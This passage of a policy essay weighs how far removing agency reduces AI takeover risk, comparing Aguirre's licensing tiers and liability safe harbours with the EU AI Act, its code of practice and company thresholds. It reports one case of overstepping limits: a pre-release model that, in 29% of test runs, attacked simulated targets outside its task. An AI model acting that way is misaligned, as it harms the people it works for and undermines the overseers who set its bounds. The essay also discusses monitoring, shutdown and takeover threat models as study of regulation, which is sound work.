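Some people will worry that a partial measure breeds false assurance, since an operator who hears that a system is passive may stop watching it closely. In the three-layer example, suppose the operator relaxes until monitoring misses 50% of attempts instead of 10%. If failures are independent, an attempt then succeeds 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. An agentic system with the original monitoring carries the same risk, so the operator's carelessness has cancelled the whole benefit of making the system passive.

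This is a real danger, but it counts more heavily against the strong claim that the risk is gone. Describing the removal as one layer gives operators a reason to keep the others. But the description alone is weak protection, because monitoring costs money and a passive system may run for years without incident. Operators could guard against the temptation to cut monitoring by basing the amount on the system's capability and access, and not reducing it because the system is called "passive".

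A second worry is that the removal loses benefits and shifts development to less careful builders. Dung and Mai call whatever developers give up to make a system safe its *safety tax*. They note that building only AI as weak as that of 2010 would prevent catastrophe, but the tax would be so high that many developers would refuse to accept it. They consider the tax a central weakness of Scientist AI, because they expect Scientist AI to be much less capable than conventionally trained models for the foreseeable future.

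The effect could be so large that a safer product raises the total risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful company and a careless one each supply half of all AI systems. The careful company's agents carry a risk of 3% each, its passive systems would carry 1%, and the careless company's agents carry 10%. The average risk is 6.5% while both sell agents. If the careful company switches to passive systems and its share falls to 30%, the average rises to 7.3%. The switch would reduce the average only if the careful company kept at least 39% of the market.

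The reply depends on how many customers would leave, which is probably far fewer in scientific research than in customer service. Dung and Mai propose publicly funded projects, which don't face the same commercial pressure, and political action to make developers more willing to accept the tax. Licensing and liability rules could also make careless builders bear more of the cost. Without at least one of these measures, this is the most serious objection to removing agency from products that compete with agents. It is much weaker against a passive system used alongside agents, for instance to check their proposed actions.

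Finally, supporters of non-agentic AI may rightly object that "only a layer" undersells a measure that closes the worst pathway. In the earlier example with five pathways, removing agency eliminated the 5% risk that one AI system would seize control by itself, which was most of the 8.1% total. Removing agency also avoids relying on monitoring to catch every attempt, because a system that truly has no goals won't make any.

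A single layer of defence can still be important, like the containment building around a nuclear reactor. In the five-pathway example, the remaining risk came from what people do with AI, so better evidence that agency is absent wouldn't reduce it. Someone convinced that a system will stay passive could reasonably rely on that as the main protection against a takeover started by the system, and focus most of the remaining effort on how people use it.

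## Writing the judgement into a rule

An assessor may conclude that a system carries a fifth of the risk of a full agent, but an official must still either grant it a licence or refuse one. Most legal duties either apply or don't, so rules need thresholds even when risk works like a dial. For example, countries limit the alcohol in a driver's blood, although the danger of a crash rises with every drink. A driver just over the limit is hardly more dangerous than one just under it, but the limit is workable because police can measure alcohol at the roadside and drivers know the rule in advance.

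Lines also give developers a reason to build systems that sit just below them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system causes $100 million of harm a year. If it is above the line, its developer is strictly liable and pays for all of it. If it is below, the developer pays only where victims can prove fault, which they can do for a fifth of the harm. A small design change that moves the system below the line might reduce the harm by only $2 million but cut the developer's bill from $100 million to $19.6 million.

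Developers and regulators will also argue about measurement. Suppose the limit is an agency score of 0.5 and the test has a standard error of 0.1. A system with a true score of 0.55 will score below the limit 31% of the time. If its developer can take the test three times and submit the lowest score, the chance rises to 67%. A regulator could reduce these chances to 7% and 19% by acting at 0.4 instead, but a system with a true score of 0.35 would then fail a single test 31% of the time. Requiring developers to submit every result has much smaller drawbacks than acting at 0.4.

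Systems below a line can also pose more total risk than those above it. If ten systems above the line each have a 1% chance of causing a serious incident in a year, and a thousand below it each have a 0.02% chance, a regulator who watches only the ten will miss two-thirds of the expected incidents. A rule with several lines reduces this problem because systems below the top line still have some duties. Each step up also adds fewer duties, so a developer gains less by avoiding it.

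### Aguirre's tiers

Aguirre proposes a licensing scheme with five risk tiers, based mainly on how many of the three properties are strong. Several tiers require a *safety case*, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

| Tier | Systems in it | Duties before training | Duties before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Strong in none of the three | None | None |
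| RT-1 | Strong in one | None | Depend on risk and use; may include an approved safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case that keeps the risk of major harm below an authorised level, plus independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees such a limit, plus requirements such as a kill switch that nobody can remove |
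| RT-4 | Above either compute limit | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The compute limits are 10²⁷ FLOP (floating-point operations, or steps of arithmetic) for training a model and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running it (inference). By Aguirre's estimate of one chip's speed, about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach the inference limit. A cluster working at that rate would reach the training limit in about 116 days. The ban would last until countries agreed to lift it.

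The table of tiers describes RT-4 as any model that "also" exceeds a limit, which could limit the tier to models already in RT-3. But elsewhere Aguirre applies the caps to every AI model. A narrow weather model that used 10²⁷ FLOP would therefore be illegal, although it might have no route to a takeover. He accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, but chooses it because officials can measure it.

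The other tiers depend on his definitions of "strong":

- Autonomy is strong if a system can perform many-step tasks or complex actions that matter in the real world without significant human oversight, or if somebody can easily make it do so.
- Generality is strong if a system has a wide range of uses, performs tasks for which nobody specifically trained it, and has a significant ability to learn new ones.
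- Intelligence is strong if a system matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general model has to do this across a broad range of tasks.

Aguirre gives several examples of systems that do or don't meet each definition. The table uses his examples where available and classifies the remaining cases by his wording.

| System | Strong autonomy | Strong generality | Strong intelligence | Tier |
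|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | No | No | Yes | RT-1 |
| GPT-4 | No | Yes | No | RT-1 |
| o3 | Disputable | Yes | Yes | RT-2 or RT-3 |
| Superhuman self-driving car | Yes | No | Yes | RT-2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Yes | Yes | RT-3, or RT-4 above a compute limit |

The tier of OpenAI's o3, a 2025 reasoning model, can depend on how an assessor interprets the word "easily". Aguirre names o3 as an example of strong intelligence but doesn't classify its autonomy. If an assessor treats it as a model that answers questions, it belongs in RT-2. But an engineer can give it tools and run it in a loop within an afternoon, and if it then completes long tasks reliably, it belongs in RT-3. The developer would have to get a plan approved before training, when nobody yet knows how well the finished model will work in a loop.

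Counting strong properties is a poor guide to accidents. A self-driving car that drives worse than an expert is strong only in autonomy, so it falls into RT-1. When the manufacturer improves it beyond expert level, it moves up to RT-2, even though it now has fewer accidents. The RT-2 safety case should at least be easy to write, because the car has no obvious way to cause a large-scale disaster.

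GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, is much easier to place. It writes software, does advanced mathematics and works through long tasks with tools. The Next Web reported that month that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested a pre-release version without its cyber safeguards. In 29% of runs, it completed an unrequested simulated attack on targets outside its task. OpenAI could still dispute that Astra matches experts across "a broad range" of tasks, since current models are weaker at work with slow or ambiguous feedback. An authority would also need OpenAI's compute figures to decide between RT-3 and RT-4.

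### Two instruments with different models of risk

Aguirre's liability rule combines the same three properties differently from licensing. It exempts a system from strict liability, under what he calls a *safe harbour*, if the system is weak, narrow or passive. Lacking any one of the three properties is enough, so each works as a gate. Under licensing, each strong property adds duties, so the duties depend on a count of the strong properties.

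Under the two rules, the developer of a very capable, general but passive system faces no strict liability, but still has to register the system, pass independent audits and get a safety case approved. These duties would be pointless if a missing property removed the danger entirely, but if it only reduces the danger, the full safe harbour from strict liability is harder to defend.

There is a practical case for having both liability and licensing. Liability applies after harm has happened, and a developer in a safe harbour is still liable for negligence. Governments could clarify liability quickly, while a licensing agency would take years to set up. Aguirre expects the safe harbours to become lighter regulatory regimes once that agency exists, which would replace the gate with something more like a dial. The risk is that a legislature passes only the liability rules and so adopts the gate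 model without debating it.

The definitions in the two schemes also leave gaps. An assistant might manage five steps alone but usually get lost after ten. That is too much independence to count as passive under the liability rule, but it may not be enough to count as strong in autonomy. If the assistant is also expert and general, the licensing scheme would put it in RT-2 as a system missing one property, while the liability rule might be stricter and give it no safe harbour.

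"Weak" is open to manipulation because it means roughly below human expert level at the system's *intended* tasks. A company could describe a general agent as a scheduling assistant and show that it schedules badly, even though it is excellent at hacking. An assessor should therefore test the tasks relevant to the harm, regardless of how the company describes the system.

A safe harbour based on compute creates another mismatch. Aguirre would set it at least ten times below the caps, which means no more than 10²⁶ FLOP for training. A model that is strong in all three properties but used less compute than that would be in RT-3 for licensing yet exempt from strict liability. Its developer would need only credible estimates of the compute, not a safety case.

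As algorithms improve, more models would qualify. Aguirre cites a study in which the compute needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today would need only about 10²⁵ in five years. He accepts that if the most capable systems improved this fast, a compute limit wouldn't stay useful for long.

### The virology exception

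An expert virology system that is narrow and passive is strong only in intelligence. Counting its strengths therefore puts it in RT-1, the same tier as AlphaFold, with no duties before training. Aguirre says in a footnote that it should probably go in a higher tier because some uses are risky enough to need more scrutiny.

He is right to make the exception, because he designed his count around loss of control, and low generality and agency offer little protection against misuse. But the same reasoning would support exceptions for chemistry and hacking. A separate rule for weapons, based on expertise in the relevant field, would be more consistent. The US executive order of 2023, since rescinded, did something similar with compute, setting its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations for most models but at 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

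Aguirre attaches the exception only to licensing. Under his liability rule, the virology system could still qualify for a safe harbour on two grounds, because it is narrow and because it is passive. Lawmakers could easily close this gap. Aguirre notes that people who transport infectious agents already face strict liability if the cargo escapes, and the same reasoning could cover a system that helps somebody make such an agent.

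### The European Union's test

The EU's AI Act, law since 2024, places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, a model falls into this class if it has high-impact capabilities or if the European Commission designates it as equivalent. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have such capabilities. This threshold is a hundredth of Aguirre's cap, but crossing it brings duties to assess and reduce risk, not a ban.

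Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria for designation. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* gives examples, including the number of users, the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can access. In its answers to common questions, the Service Desk adds that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive".

A high level of agency can therefore bring a model into the class, but a low level doesn't keep one out. A provider can contest the presumption, but showing that a model is passive wouldn't obviously rebut it, because the presumption concerns capability. Generality, by contrast, is a gate, since these duties cover only general-purpose models. The table compares the rules for three hypothetical systems, all at expert level.

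| System | Aguirre's liability rule | Aguirre's licensing scheme | EU systemic-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| General agent, 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Strict | RT-3 | Presumed to apply |
| Passive general model, 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Fault-based | RT-2 | Presumed to apply |
| Narrow, passive virology model, 10²⁴ FLOP | Fault-based | RT-1, or higher by exception | Probably don't apply |

The EU is stricter than Aguirre on the passive generalist but leaves a wider gap in its coverage of the virology model. A lawmaker who worries mainly about people misusing passive systems should prefer the EU's treatment of the generalist, but would need another law to cover the virology model.

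The Act's first major revision, a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and kept the compute line, the 10²⁵ presumption in Article 51. The amendments postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The separate duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine the providers of these models since 2 August 2026.

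Enforcement has started with requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first to 24 August 2026, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates it to 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set covered safety, security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, can evaluate a model itself.

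The threshold may already cover too many models. Independent experts led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the Act. They assumed that the chapter's duties would fall on only 5 to 15 providers, but warned in 2025 that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years. They urged the Commission, which can change the threshold without new legislation, to consider thresholds based on capability as well.

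Their concern arises because the recital defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the field advances, while the compute threshold stays fixed until someone changes it. But a purely relative standard is also flawed, because a model that can help people make a dangerous virus doesn't become harmless when a competitor releases a better model.

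### Capabilities, propensities and affordances

The code separates the sources of risk more finely than either Aguirre's scheme or the Act. It lists 14 capabilities, such as hacking and long-term planning, and 10 propensities, which are tendencies such as power-seeking or colluding with other AI systems. Another 13 entries cover affordances and circumstances, including access to tools, the level of human oversight and the number of users.

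Autonomy, in Aguirre's sense, appears in all three lists. The ability to operate autonomously is a capability, a tendency to pursue goals harmfully is a propensity, and the amount of human oversight belongs with the affordances. A developer who describes a model as "not agentic" would have to specify which of these they mean. The answer matters because an operator can quickly change the amount of oversight but can't so easily give the model a new ability.

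A provider that signs the code must assess at least four risks separately: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each, it sets measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, and it may also base them on propensities. So a provider can't base a tier only on a model's lack of goals. It can still use that lack as evidence that the risk within a tier is acceptable, if it leaves a safety margin in case tests miss something or safeguards fail.

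The code applies to models, but its assessments must consider other software that people can foreseeably combine with them. Evaluators must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, and they must test it with the kinds of tools that ordinary customers will give it. Together these requirements come close to testing whether somebody can restore a missing property.

Its definition of loss of control is narrower than the outcome in the five-pathway example, because it covers only cases where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down *a model*. A society could gradually lose control while every model still had a working off switch. Providers are also expected to consider risks to democratic processes and risks from concentrated power, but these aren't among the four risks that every provider must assess.

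Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited certain AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that the ban on selling a system depends on its purpose or safeguards, not just its capability. The ban applies only if the system is intended to generate such material, or if it lacks adequate safeguards and can produce the material foreseeably and repeatedly "without significant technical modification".

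This rule depends on how easily people can get the harmful result and what safeguards are in place, which reflects the risk better than a count of properties does. It would suit a passive model that becomes dangerous when run in a loop. But it works for images partly because regulators can see the output and correct the rule after the first failures. For AI takeover, they would need to judge the safeguards before any failure had happened.

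### Company thresholds and the inability argument

AI companies also set their own thresholds, usually for one kind of harm at a time. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, one way for a model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. This criterion combines capability with autonomy but requires skill in only one field, so a narrow hacking agent could meet it.

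Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons don't require autonomy. CB-1 concerns giving people with basic technical training significant help with known kinds of weapon. CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do far more damage. A passive model that gave expert answers could cross either, so the thresholds don't need an exception for virology.

These thresholds affect real releases. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber level, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have access to its full cyber abilities. Anthropic judged in its system card that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2. But each company writes its own thresholds, judges its own models and can change what happens when a model crosses one. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had weakened its pledge to pause development if its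 safeguards were inadequate.

A company that places a model below a threshold is usually arguing that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and three colleagues, calls this an *inability argument* and describes three other ways to argue that an AI system is safe. A developer can argue that outside controls would stop the system from causing a catastrophe, that it is trustworthy despite being able to do harm, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. Inability was the simplest argument to make in 2024, because developers could point to tasks that their models plainly failed.

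Later that year, Arthur Goemans and colleagues published a template for applying the argument to cyberattacks. A developer first describes how an attack could cause serious harm, then chooses tests that stand in for the hard steps, and finally shows that the model fails them even when skilled people try to get its best performance. The argument breaks down if the developer missed an easier form of attack, if the tests are harder than the real steps, or if the testers didn't try hard enough.

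As models have improved, companies have increasingly had to start from the opposite assumption. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. In August, it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, so it restricted internal work on the model before making a final classification. Strengthening safeguards when the risk is uncertain puts the burden of proof on the developer, where it belongs when the possible harm is irreversible.

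The EU code has a comparative version of the argument. A provider can avoid some duties by showing that a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks it has already found acceptable. The new model must score at most negligibly higher on relevant tests, and the provider must not foresee any materially different way it could cause harm. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or meet the full duties.

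The claim that a system is safe because it lacks agency or generality is also an inability argument, but it is harder to demonstrate than the claim that a system lacks a particular capability. If a model fails every hacking test, other people can check those failures, whereas a test that finds no goals may have missed them. A claim that a model lacks goals therefore also needs evidence about how the developer trained it, and regulators should be slower to accept that claim on test results alone.

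### A template for the decision

An official can record the whole judgement on one page. In this invented example, a company wants to move a capable, general research model from full licensing to lighter duties because the model is passive. It runs only on the company's own servers.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Nearly everyone permanently loses the ability to change who or what governs them |
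| Pathways | With agency, the model would add a 0.10% yearly risk by acting on its own initiative; people directing it add 0.02% |
| Evidence of absence | The training gave no reward for results in the world, and tests found no preference about anything after the current answer |
| Chance of restoration | 20% |
| Other layers | Monitoring and shutdown together fail in 25% of attempts, whoever starts them |
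| Residual risk | (0.20 × 0.10% + 0.02%) × 0.25 = 0.01% a year |
| What would reopen the judgement | A new version, new tools, theft, or evidence that changes any number above |

If the authorised level is 0.02% a year, the company qualifies for the lighter duties. If the same model had agency, its risk would be 0.03% and the company wouldn't qualify. The company doesn't qualify for a complete exemption, because without monitoring and shutdown the risk would be 0.04%, twice the authorised level.

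The official should fill in a separate page for weapons, where a system's lack of agency would lower the estimated risk much less. Gradual loss of human influence can't be assessed on a page about one product, so somebody has to track it across the whole economy. The authorised level for each system also has to be set from a total for all systems. Fifty systems at 0.02% each would use up a yearly allowance of about 1%.

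The numbers are guesses, but they show which changes would alter the decision. The company would lose its lighter duties if the chance of restoration rose above 60%, or if the other layers failed more than half the time. Neither is close, so the official needn't argue about whether the chance of restoration is 15% or 25%. Theft of the model is a much bigger threat. It could make restoration certain and disable the other layers, raising the risk to 0.12%, six times the authorised level. The official would do better to spend the inspection budget on the company's security than on another test for hidden goals.

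Signatories to the EU code must already state the foreseeable conditions under which their case for a model would no longer hold. The European Commission also lists possible triggers for new tests, including more compute, wider access and new affordances. The official could add an expiry date, perhaps a year away. If the company hadn't renewed its evidence by then, the model would again be subject to the duties for systems that have the property it was judged to lack.
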